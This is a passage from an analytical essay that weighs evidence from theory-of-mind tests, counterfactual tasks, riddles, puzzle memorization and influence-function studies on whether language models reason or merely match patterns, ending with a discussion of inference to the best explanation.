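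A correction to the paper shows how easily the model's answers changed. Ullman first reported that the model also failed the second sentence about the transparent bag, but he later found an extra space in his prompt before "Sam finds the bag". The model favoured chocolate at 53% with the space and popcorn at 58% without it. The correction removes one of the failures he reported but strengthens his general point, because an extra space has no bearing on what Sam can see.

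### Why one failure can outweigh many successes

Ullman expected the objection that the failures he found were outliers among many successes. He answered with the example of a machine that someone claims has learned to multiply. It gets 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is above 99%, but the failure suggests that it never learned a general method, which should still work after simple changes to the numbers.

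The example is persuasive because storage and multiplication would lead to different answers to the last question, not because failures deserve more weight than successes. A machine that had stored the times tables and a machine that multiplies would both get the 100 easy products right, so those answers can't help anyone decide between the two. If the machine had answered the last question with 55,593, that one success would have counted heavily against a stored table, just as a single correct sum of twenty random numbers was enough for Levesque to rule out his enormous book. Questions on which the rival explanations disagree deserve extra weight, whether the machine gets them right or wrong.

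Ullman also wants researchers to start from a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind. People see faces in clouds and attribute minds to things that have none, so he thinks they will too readily attribute one to a machine that talks. Separately, he rejects Kosinski's dilemma because a test can be valid for children without being valid for a language model, which receives vastly more text and probably has a different structure. He cites Block's paper on the talking machine for the point that people judge one another's minds partly by what they believe about the underlying process.

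This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it would apply equally to a model that passed every alteration. Ullman could not use GPT-3.5's failures as evidence against that model. To argue that it lacked theory of mind, he would need evidence about the process that produced its answers.

### Kosinski's revised tests

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a later version of the same paper, Kosinski (2023) objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. He is right that a few selected failures don't show how often a model fails. Ullman wrote that he had not listed every case he tried, so readers cannot tell how many alterations GPT-3.5 passed. But Kosinski's objection doesn't answer the point about multiplication, which concerns how the model produced its successes.

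Kosinski also objected that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A model that fails the transparent-bag story may track beliefs correctly but misunderstand transparency. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) tested this by changing that story in small steps. The results suggest that models often miss the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. This may explain the failure on the transparent bag, but the story where Sam writes the label herself and the question about Mark do not involve transparency.

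Kosinski also rebuilt his tests so that each task had the original story and three controls in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the bag story, Sam looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Each of the four stories also had a reversed version, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. The model had to complete two sentences per story, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, and it solved the task only if all 16 completions were right.

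GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 75%, still level with six-year-olds. The scoring makes it hard to tell whether the GPT-3.5 result confirms Ullman's suspicion across the whole set of tasks. A model that got each completion right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 16 right, and so solve the task, only about 19% of the time (0.9^16). The 20% could therefore come from a model that usually followed the stories but made occasional errors, or from one that gave the answer the label suggested whenever the label was wrong. Counting how many failed controls received the false-belief answer would distinguish the two.

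Kosinski argued that recalling similar stories would not be enough for GPT-4 to solve the controls, because it would need something like theory of mind to adapt the remembered solutions. This conclusion is premature, because a heuristic could also produce the right answers. The rule "if Sam looked inside or someone told her, name the contents; otherwise name the label" gives the right belief in all four versions of the bag story and in their reversals, but it fails when Sam cannot read or wrote the label herself. The controls rule out the cruder rule that the character is always wrong, but not richer heuristics. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) similarly asked for tests of further alternatives, such as associative learning, of the sort that researchers on animal minds have developed over decades.

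### Theory-of-mind tests since then

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its failures are no evidence about the models of 2026. Rerunning the same eight stories on a newer model would be weak evidence, since the stories have been public since 2023 and the model may have trained on them. Ullman foresaw this problem and declined to publish a program for generating alterations. Developers could have trained a model on the program's output until it covered the likely questions, without anyone learning whether the model reasoned about beliefs.

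Later work on story tests produced mixed results, and some of the successes were misleading. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or exceeded them on false beliefs and indirect requests but struggled to detect faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realizing it. LLaMA2, a model from Meta, beat people at faux pas, but follow-up tests suggested that it simply tended to attribute ignorance to the characters, which happens to suit that test.

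*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which Ullman co-wrote, traces much of the continuing disagreement to the unsettled question of whether a model should match only people's behavior or also the computations behind it. In 2026, Keller and Eisenmann still presented the matter as disputed.

Some researchers have used games instead of stories. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. An algorithm played the employer, chose whether to inspect, and adapted to the player's expectations. GPT-5's average payoff was 26.6, not significantly different from the human players' average. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, but 27.8 when the prompt made it predict the employer's choice before each move.

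In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people. A model can't retrieve the winning moves from a web page when the opponent reacts to its play. It might still succeed by learning regularities in the opponent's choices, so the researchers compared players' choices with those predicted by several simple strategies, ranging from learning by reward alone to anticipating how one's own moves affect the opponent. Results like these make it difficult to argue from Ullman's stories that current models can only repeat the plots of psychology tests.

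### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues looked for the same weakness across many kinds of task. They compared how GPT-4 and other models of the time did on ordinary tasks and on counterfactual versions of them, such as addition in other bases or chess with the knights and bishops swapped. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the idea formally. A task is a function f_w that turns an input x into an output y, given a set of assumptions w about the world. The counterfactual version keeps f and x the same and changes only w.

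Across 11 tasks, the models did substantially worse under the changed assumptions, whether or not the prompt asked them to work step by step. The researchers also checked that the models had taken in the new rule, for example by asking which number comes after a given one in the new base. GPT-4 usually passed this check, so overlooking the words "in base 9" probably doesn't explain most of its errors.

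The scores were still above chance in most cases, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign of some ability at the underlying tasks. For base-9 sums, this concedes a lot to the other side, because a model that often gets them right must be using the rule somehow. The gap shows that the model's method worked less reliably on unfamiliar cases, but not that it had no method for familiar ones. The share of wrong answers that were base-10 totals would be better evidence on that question than the number of wrong answers.

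In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, several of whom later worked on *The Illusion of Thinking*, made milder changes. They turned 100 problems from a well-known set of school mathematics questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Scores varied from one set of versions to another, and most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The drop was several points for some small models and close to zero for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

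Mirzadeh and colleagues' best-known test added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding such clauses lowered scores by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write out its working at length before answering. The researchers hypothesized that the models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

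The answer 185 is better evidence for that hypothesis than any of the averages. In school problems, nearly every number has a use, and "but five of them" usually introduces a subtraction. A model that follows this pattern will get 185, which random slips would rarely produce. The overall drop in accuracy also includes every other kind of error a model can make on a longer question. The hypothesis is also too strong for o1-preview, which still solved most of the problems with misleading clauses. It could have a tendency to use every number and also a method that often overrides that tendency.

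### A modest fall on rewritten code

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion in *RepoReasoner* from score drops of only a few points. They tested seven models on Python software spread over many files. Programmers write small tests that call part of a program and specify what it should return. In each of 858 questions, the researchers hid the expected result and asked the model to supply it, which requires following the code from file to file. To check for memorization, they also used an automated tool to rewrite the tests with new inputs and new correct results.

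When the models received exactly the files that the program used, all seven did worse on the rewritten tests, by 3.0 to 8.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, the best of them, fell from 69.1% to 65.0% on its first attempts, and GPT-4.1-Mini fell from 66.6% to 58.8%. Wang and colleagues concluded that all the models rely partly on memorization.

Their data do not establish this. They describe the rewritten tests as logically identical to the originals. The program under test is the same, but the rewriting tool's task was to design "a more complex test case" with edge cases and different types of data. In their illustration, the new input contains invalid attributes, so the model has to notice an error that the original input did not raise. Someone who had seen neither version and worked both out could well score a few points lower on the harder one.

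Another part of the study makes memorization a less likely explanation for the size of the drops in score. In a more realistic condition, a search program chose the files, and some of the necessary code could be missing. Remembering the original result should be at least as useful there, because the model has less to work with. Yet the drops almost disappeared, with none exceeding 2.5 points, and one model did slightly better on the rewritten tests when it received the smaller selection of files. This is roughly what one would expect if the models were mostly tracing the code when they had all of it, and the rewriting made the tracing harder.

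The models may still remember some of these tests, because the software is public. Researchers could check this directly by counting how often a model answers a rewritten test with the result from the original. Liu and colleagues did this for school problems after changing the numbers. Even if remembered answers explained the entire fall in accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 still answered 65% of the rewritten tests correctly, and some form of pattern matching would have to account for those as well.

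### Errors in a predicted direction

Language models learn by assigning probabilities to text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. One such task is decoding a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, because shifting the letters back works equally well for any message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

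This result is stronger evidence than an ordinary fall in scores because the researchers derived its direction from a theory of how the models work. Both kinds of message also required the same shifting of letters, so the improbable ones were not harder for a mechanical decoder. But GPT-4 must have done some decoding, because guessing alone could not get 13% of the improbable messages exactly right. A person reading a smudged letter also combines what is on the page with what people usually write, and so recovers "see you tomorrow" more easily than a string of unrelated words. The experiment shows that the probability of the answer influenced GPT-4's output, not that it was the only influence.

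McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1-preview, which had been trained on written reasoning. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, applied the same approach to newer models. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The traditional answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday follows Sunday. A model that responds to the form of the question would be expected to keep looking for a trick.

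Nine models answered each question ten times, with a one-sentence explanation and without any extended reasoning mode. They averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered questions, which were plain questions that resembled riddles. Most of the questions are open-ended, so guessing would score far below 50.7%. The altered questions were not inherently harder, since a hundred people at Princeton scored 80.5% on them and 50.5% on the riddles.

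The models' mistakes on the plain questions were mostly of the predicted type: 90.8% involved a wordplay answer or some other inventive reading where a literal one was enough. Because any inventive reading counts, the prediction covers a type of error rather than an exact answer. The researchers therefore added a more specific test, in which they gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

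The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If a model would otherwise solve an altered riddle half the time, one standard deviation more recall is associated with an estimated drop to about 43%. The effect is modest and only a correlation, but a general improvement in reading would not raise one score and lower the other.

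The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Real riddles | Plain questions | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
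| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is sensible, since most questions worded like riddles are riddles. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the particular question needs one. This fits most of Claude Opus 4.6's answers under these conditions, since the study estimates that it looked for an inventive reading in about 78% of the plain questions.

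Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the original riddle's answer in about 3% of cases, although it recalled just as many of the riddles almost word for word. Its score still fell by ten points, but seldom because it confused the altered questions with the originals. Memorizing a riddle therefore does not by itself make a model give the old answer, and the researchers' general conclusion that current models have not achieved flexible reasoning fits some of the nine models much better than others.

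## The case for explanations between memorization and reasoning

Neither argument easily accounts for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had memorized many of the riddles and still solved most of the altered ones. Some researchers think both arguments fail because the pair of explanations in step 4 leaves out a process that would produce both the successes and the failures. They disagree about what that process is, and some of their proposals are much closer to reasoning than others.

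### Context-directed extrapolation

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, call the missing process context-directed extrapolation. They use "extrapolation" in its mathematical sense of using relationships within the known data to estimate values beyond it. During training, a model learns many regularities, which they call priors. The prompt determines which priors the model uses, and the model extends them to the case at hand.

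Their simplest example is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". Llama 3 70B continues it with 12, because each sum in the prompt is one too high. This version is a base model, trained only to predict the next token. Its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights, is called in-context learning.

Most people use models that developers have also trained to follow instructions. Bonial and colleagues argue that a description of the task can replace the examples for these models. In one puzzle they cite, the model must use clues such as "the black book is to the left of the blue" to work out which of five books on a shelf is leftmost. Base models fail at such puzzles unless the prompt contains solved examples, while instruction-tuned models can solve them from the description alone. In about a thousand experiments, Sheng Lu and colleagues found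 that the tasks base models can do with examples overlap heavily with those that instruction-tuned models can do without them, which suggests a common mechanism.

On this account, the bakery question contains two conflicting cues. The words "base 9" cue what the model learned about number bases, while the rolls and the baker cue ordinary addition, which is far more common in training text. The model answers 63 if the first cue is stronger and 62 if the second is. This explains both answers without assuming that the model reasons when it is right and repeats memorized text when it is wrong.

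Evidence against plain copying comes from made-up phrases and words. In *Dancing with Deer* (2025), Bonial, Julia Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi invented idioms such as "winking at pringles", meaning to indulge in frivolity. They gave models a definition and one example, then used the phrase in a new way. When asked about a meeting where everyone is winking at a bunch of chips, GPT-4o replied that it was probably not a productive use of time. In *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) also describe a test called WinoDict, which takes the sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators, replaces "feared" with the invented verb "plested", and defines the verb in the prompt. Models can still work out who "they" refers to, even though they can have no stored associations with "plest".

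These results rule out a stored answer, but they are less useful for distinguishing extrapolation from reasoning, because a model that reasons would also substitute the definition and continue. A better test keeps the task fixed and varies how familiar its material is. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had shown that when token A is followed by B and A later reappears, models can predict B, even when the tokens are random. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues found in 2025 that models do this less well when the tokens are rare in the training data. The rule "repeat whatever came after A last time" is equally easy to apply to common and rare tokens, so a model that had fully learned it should not do worse on rare ones.

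Bonial and colleagues also set a limit on what extrapolation can achieve, using a scale from education that runs from remembering to understanding to applying. A student who understands what a verb is can explain it and recognize examples. A linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unknown language is applying that knowledge, because nobody has told her how to group the words. Bonial and colleagues think models reach understanding, in this educational sense, but not application. Their evidence includes the counterfactual tasks of Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues and a 2023 study of faux pas, in which the best models scored 0.4 and children aged nine to eleven averaged 0.82. Those models are now several generations old, so the claim needs evidence from newer ones.

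The account leads to two predictions. First, Bonial and colleagues predict that rewording a prompt without changing the task will change a model's answers more than disrupting the cue that selects the priors while keeping the prompt's surface form. This is puzzling, since one would expect disrupting the cue to do more damage if the cue directs the model. Second, where the priors are weak or ambiguous, a model's results on problems of application should vary widely, even if it still does well on tests of recall and understanding.

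Bonial and colleagues also state what would falsify their account. It is "incomplete" if a model maintains its performance on application problems after the prompt has been changed to rule out the training priors. They consider only language models that work with text alone, which excludes agents (which act over many steps and receive feedback), models with tools, and systems that combine a language model with explicit symbolic machinery.

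Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial concede that for base models, their account can't be distinguished from stochastic parroting, because you can describe the examples in a prompt as a long text and the right answer as its most likely continuation. They argue that the two differ for instruction-tuned models, but this depends on their narrow definition of parroting as producing the statistically most likely next token after the immediate input. Instruction-tuned models also produce likely tokens, and their extra training has changed which tokens are likely. The bookshelf puzzle is therefore evidence against the view that today's chatbots only continue internet text, which few people hold.

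### Tracing answers to training documents

Claims about what models learn from their training data are easier to assess if we can find the documents involved. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find them for two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

The direct method would be to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see how its answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. If f is the log-probability of an answer, the estimated influence of a document x on it is

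−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) describes how the model's prediction error on the document changes with the weights, and ∇f describes how the answer's log-probability changes with them. H measures the curvature of the overall training error, which determines how far one document can move the weights. A score of 1 means the document raises the log-probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

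Ruis and colleagues computed these scores for 5 million documents. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations. The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They contained the answers to 7.4% of the mathematical questions for the smaller model and none for the larger.

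For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain answers to individual steps, which a keyword search found in lower-ranked documents. The highly ranked documents often showed how to do the calculation. For every slope question, the larger model's top 100 included documents that explained the method in mathematics or computer code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others in the same way, whatever numbers the questions contained. The researchers mostly found no such pattern for factual questions, or for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no calculation.

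The sample covers only part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers, and their view is supported by how relevant the documents they did find were. They also acknowledge that some of the shared influence seems to come from how documents lay out their steps. A more basic limitation is that influence scores show which documents a model learned from, but not what it learned from them. A page with the slope formula could teach a model the formula, or a rule of thumb that works for small whole numbers.

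This is also less of a middle position than it seems. If the models did learn the formula and can apply it to any two points, they have "memorized" it only in the widest of the four senses, as schoolchildren memorize addition. They also reason, if reasoning means taking steps that carry over to new cases with the same structure. An admirer of the models could accept everything Ruis and colleagues found, while a sceptic would need evidence that the procedure fails outside a familiar range.

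### Memorizing puzzles and learning from them

A model can memorize a set of problems and also learn a method from them, although both arguments treat memorization as an alternative to reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

Suppose Ava says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knaves". No knight could say what Ben says, so Ben is a knave. His statement is therefore false, which makes Ava a knight. If Ben says "At least one of us is a knave" instead, the solution reverses, and Ben is the knight. A small change of this kind separates a model that works out the solution from one that remembers it. The researchers generated puzzles with two to eight people, along with altered versions that had different solutions, and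 defined a memorization score:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves after the alteration. The score is therefore the share of all puzzles that the model solves only in their original form.

Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all the training puzzles of the easier sizes, and memorization scores reached about 50% on puzzles with eight people. Yet both models generally improved on puzzles they had never seen, including puzzles with more or fewer people than the ones they trained on. When GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no working, its accuracy on new ones rose from near zero to 52%, while random guessing would get 1 in 256 right. There are about 10^24 such puzzles, so stored copies of the training puzzles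 cannot explain the gain.

As training went on, the models memorized more puzzles and also became more consistent. To illustrate with invented numbers, a model might early on solve 40% of its training puzzles and miss the altered version of three quarters of those, for a memorization score of 30%. Later it might solve all of them and miss the altered version of half, for a score of 50%. The score has risen even though the model is now more likely to solve the altered version of a puzzle it has solved.

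A model using an unreliable method can also solve a puzzle and then fail its altered version, so the score overstates memorization. Xie and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing puzzles from the training set with new ones, which the models cannot have memorized. The scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, and that difference is better evidence of memorization than the scores themselves.

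Two further results are harder to interpret. Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer was wrong, but GPT-4o-mini did not. The researchers had changed the identities of a random number of people in each answer, and they suggest that Llama learned from the identities that were still right. But if every number from one to all of the people was equally likely, more than half the identities were wrong on average, which makes this explanation doubtful.

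In the other test, the puzzle defined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, and the models' accuracy fell almost to zero. This suggests that the models ignored the new definitions, but it doesn't show how they reached their answers. A model that made every deduction correctly from the usual meanings could also give a wrong answer, because the new definitions can change who is a knight and who is a knave.

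### Pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning on one scale

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are the ends of a single scale. A model's place on it depends on how much of the preceding text the model needs to choose the next token. Someone who solves an equation line by line needs only the latest line, while someone who never writes down the intermediate equations has to keep track of everything since the start. Nadgir and colleagues think a model in the second position falls back on recognizing patterns in the whole text.

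Suppose the last c tokens always determine which tokens can come next. We can then draw a de Bruijn graph, with a point for every stretch of c tokens and an arrow for every permitted next token. A piece of written working is a route through this graph, and there can be far more routes than arrows. If eleven towns lie in a row and three roads connect each town to the next, there are 30 roads but 3^10 = 59,049 routes, and a driver who knows every road can follow any route.

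Nadgir and colleagues proved that a learner needs, on average, at most |E|/ε randomly chosen routes to see every arrow used in all but a fraction ε of the possible routes, where |E| is the number of arrows. For the towns, at most 600 routes would, on average, cover 95% of the 59,049. The researchers also trained small networks on invented maps, and some learned more than 95% of the routes after training on as few as one in a hundred billion.

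They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122 with different kinds of written working. In one version, each operation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", was followed by the resulting equation, and the model got 97.3% of the answers right. When the working included the operations but not the equations, the model got 58.7% right, barely more than the 56.4% it got with no working. Without the equations, about one in six correct answers followed incorrect working, which suggests that the working contributed little to those answers.

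Writing out every equation also made the model worse at recovering from errors. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, which it then had to undo. When the probability of this was 30% at each step, the model that wrote every equation gave 190 correct answers, compared with 428 for the model that wrote none. The first model depended so heavily on the latest line that it carried mistakes forward. If the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, it tended to solve that problem instead.

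Larger models also seem to rely mainly on recent text. Nadgir and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B access to only the question and the latest part of their own working, about a tenth of its usual length. Both kept roughly 90% of their normal accuracy on school mathematics and 80% on a harder set. When Qwen3-14B had access to only a random selection of its earlier tokens, it solved almost no problems in either set.

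The experiments make a good case that written intermediate results matter, but the scale measures how local the dependencies are. It does not measure whether a step depends on the structure of the problem, which is what divides admirers from sceptics. Completing "Roses are red, violets are" takes only a few words of context, and people do it from memory. The last line of a proof may depend on a result from ten pages earlier, and following that connection is reasoning by any ordinary standard.

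The theory also poses a problem for sceptics, because it implies that showing a model is a Markov chain would not settle whether it reasons. A map of which token can follow each short stretch of text is a Markov chain, and the first of Manheim's seven claims was that language models are nothing more than that. In the equation experiment, the model closest to this description took correct steps most often. A system that follows local transitions can solve long problems if each transition is right and the working carries forward whatever later steps need.

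### Mistakes that people make too

The argument from failure depends on the assumption that a reasoner would not make a model's mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that assumption on people. They gave 142 participants and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one scenario, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around does not move Ali or the painting. In another, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, so the soup gets colder.

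People answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Details that should make no difference had large effects. For example, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Models had trouble with similar questions. Across 22 types of question, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly one model, Gemma 4 12B, favoured the right answer. When people in a second group were later shown the questions they had got wrong, they often repeated their errors and wrote justifications for them, so inattention cannot fully explain the errors.

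The researchers then examined attention heads (which they often call "neurons"), the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another. The researchers ran a model on a question, replaced one head's activity with its activity on a slightly different question, and measured how the answer changed. Some replacement questions changed the relation that determines the answer, for example from north to south, while others changed only a detail, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. This let the researchers rank heads by whether each responded more to the relation or to the detail.

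When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the attention heads most sensitive to details, the model's answers became much less like people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to relations had less effect than switching off random heads. The pattern also appeared in the combined results of 15 models. The researchers concluded that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both models and people. They do not claim that either lacks abstract models of the world, and they point out that people can reflect and recognize their mistakes.

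The conclusion is better supported for models than for people, because parts of the model were switched off to test it and no such test was done on human brains. For people, the conclusion infers a shared process from shared errors. Both original arguments are doubtful because they infer mechanism from behaviour in the same way. The measure of likeness to people is also somewhat biased towards the result, since human accuracy varied with the details of the scenarios and heads that respond to details were therefore likely to help predict it. The model's own accuracy also depended more on those heads, which partly answers this concern.

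Some of the human answers may not be reasoning errors. People usually mention a stove because it matters to the story, so a cooperative reader may assume that it heats the stew. This explanation is less convincing for the painting.

This explanation fits the strongest models least well. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) scored well above the human average, and their answers resembled people's less closely. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models have learned better patterns, but they did not examine the models' internal workings. Their study is still a problem for the argument from failure. If a response that changes with irrelevant details proves that a model does not reason, the same test would show that most people do not reason when they answer questions about stew.

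### What would count against extrapolation

Critics can object that "extrapolation from training data" can explain any result. If a model solves a problem, proponents can say that the prompt directed it to suitable priors. If it fails, they can say that the priors were weak or that the prompt selected the wrong ones. The account can't predict results unless someone can say beforehand how strong the priors are for a given problem.

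In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Manheim makes a related complaint about sceptics. He says Bender and Koller's 2020 paper claimed that no pure language model could complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". He argues that as models did things sceptics had not expected, sceptics moved towards claims about what ought to count as understanding. The arithmetic claim was wrong, but people could at least test it.

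The extrapolation account can be equally specific if researchers measure the priors independently, as Niu and colleagues did with rare tokens. Number bases offer another test. Programmers write a great deal in base 16 and almost nobody uses base 17, but adding is about as hard in both. If the account is right, a model should add much better in base 16. Equal scores over many long sums would be hard to explain by the amount of relevant training text.

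As written, the falsifier would let almost no mathematical achievement count against the account. If specialists confirmed that a model working with text alone had proved a previously unproved theorem, that would be application in Bonial and colleagues' sense, because the model would have used what it had learned to solve a new problem. But it would not meet the other condition, that the prompt rule out the training priors, because an open problem comes with a large literature of related theorems and techniques that could guide the model. A system that used a proof checker or worked as an agent would fall outside the account altogether.

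Such a proof would refute Bonial and colleagues' claim that models stop short of application. They could not defend it by saying that the model drew on known techniques, since mathematicians do the same. They have in effect made two claims. The first, that a model's abilities come from its training data, is hard to dispute and reveals little about how those abilities work. The second, that the abilities do not extend to application, is informative and could turn out to be false.

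A fairer test of the falsifier would change the mathematics itself. For example, if a ⊕ b is defined as a + b + 1, the number that leaves every other number unchanged when combined with it is −1 rather than the familiar 0, because a + (−1) + 1 = a. That example is easy, but mathematicians could use unfamiliar definitions to write much harder problems, with proofs about as long as those of ordinary theorems, where relying on familiar results would lead to wrong answers. A model that did equally well on ordinary and altered problems would fully meet the falsifier. If it did much worse on the altered ones, the gap would roughly measure how much its mathematics depends on familiar material.

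## When the failure of one explanation supports another

If the keys are either in the kitchen or in the car, and they are not in the kitchen, they must be in the car. This form of argument, called elimination, never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. But its first premise has to list every possibility. If the keys could also be at the office, ruling out the kitchen doesn't show that they are in the car. In the arguments from success and from failure, step 4 serves as that premise.

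A model either retrieved a stored answer or produced its answer in some other way. These two options cover every case, so ruling out retrieval safely establishes the second. But that conclusion is not very informative, because "some other way" includes carrying at nine, the add-one rule and context-directed extrapolation. The argument from success reaches a more specific conclusion only by giving this whole category the name of one of its members.

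The argument that a model's failures show it *only* matches patterns depends on the further assumption that a system that matches patterns on some questions does not reason on others. Experiments with knights-and-knaves puzzles make this assumption doubtful, because the models memorized many puzzles and got better at new ones during the same training.

### The best of a bad lot

Scientists rarely have a complete list of possible explanations, so they usually settle for the best one they can think of. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), you come into the kitchen in the morning and find a plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton. A burglar may have eaten there, but a housemate's midnight snack is a better explanation, so you believe it. If step 4 is an inference of this kind,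 it is the more modest claim that reasoning (or pattern matching) explains the answers better than any other available explanation.

Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the winner of such a comparison may be "the best of a bad lot". He and three co-authors restated the point in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), a reply to a critic. They argue that even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, people can choose only among the explanations they have come up with. To conclude that the winner is true, people must therefore also assume that the true explanation is among those, and van Fraassen saw no reason to think that people have a gift for finding it.

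Astronomy has an example on each side. When Uranus departed from the path Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers never found one. Physicists now accept general relativity as the explanation, which nobody had considered until Einstein worked it out in 1915.

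The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science, especially nineteenth-century theories of heredity, that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported just as well and that their successors came to accept. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, defends this "problem of unconceived alternatives" against the charge that it is a distraction, and thinks it reveals something deep about science.

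Others think van Fraassen's objection proves less than it seems to. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* describes Peter Lipton's reply that anyone who can pick the best explanation from a set must also tend to have thought of the true one. Lipton reasoned that people rank explanations using background theories, which have to be roughly true for the ranking to be any good, and which somebody once had to think of. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that the objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of the inference.

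Lipton's reply is more persuasive for a mature science than for the study of language models. Researchers have studied these systems for only a few years, and they have borrowed most of their candidate explanations (memory, reasoning, rules of thumb) from descriptions of people. If the models work in some non-human way, the true explanation could easily be missing from the list.

### When a search for rivals fails

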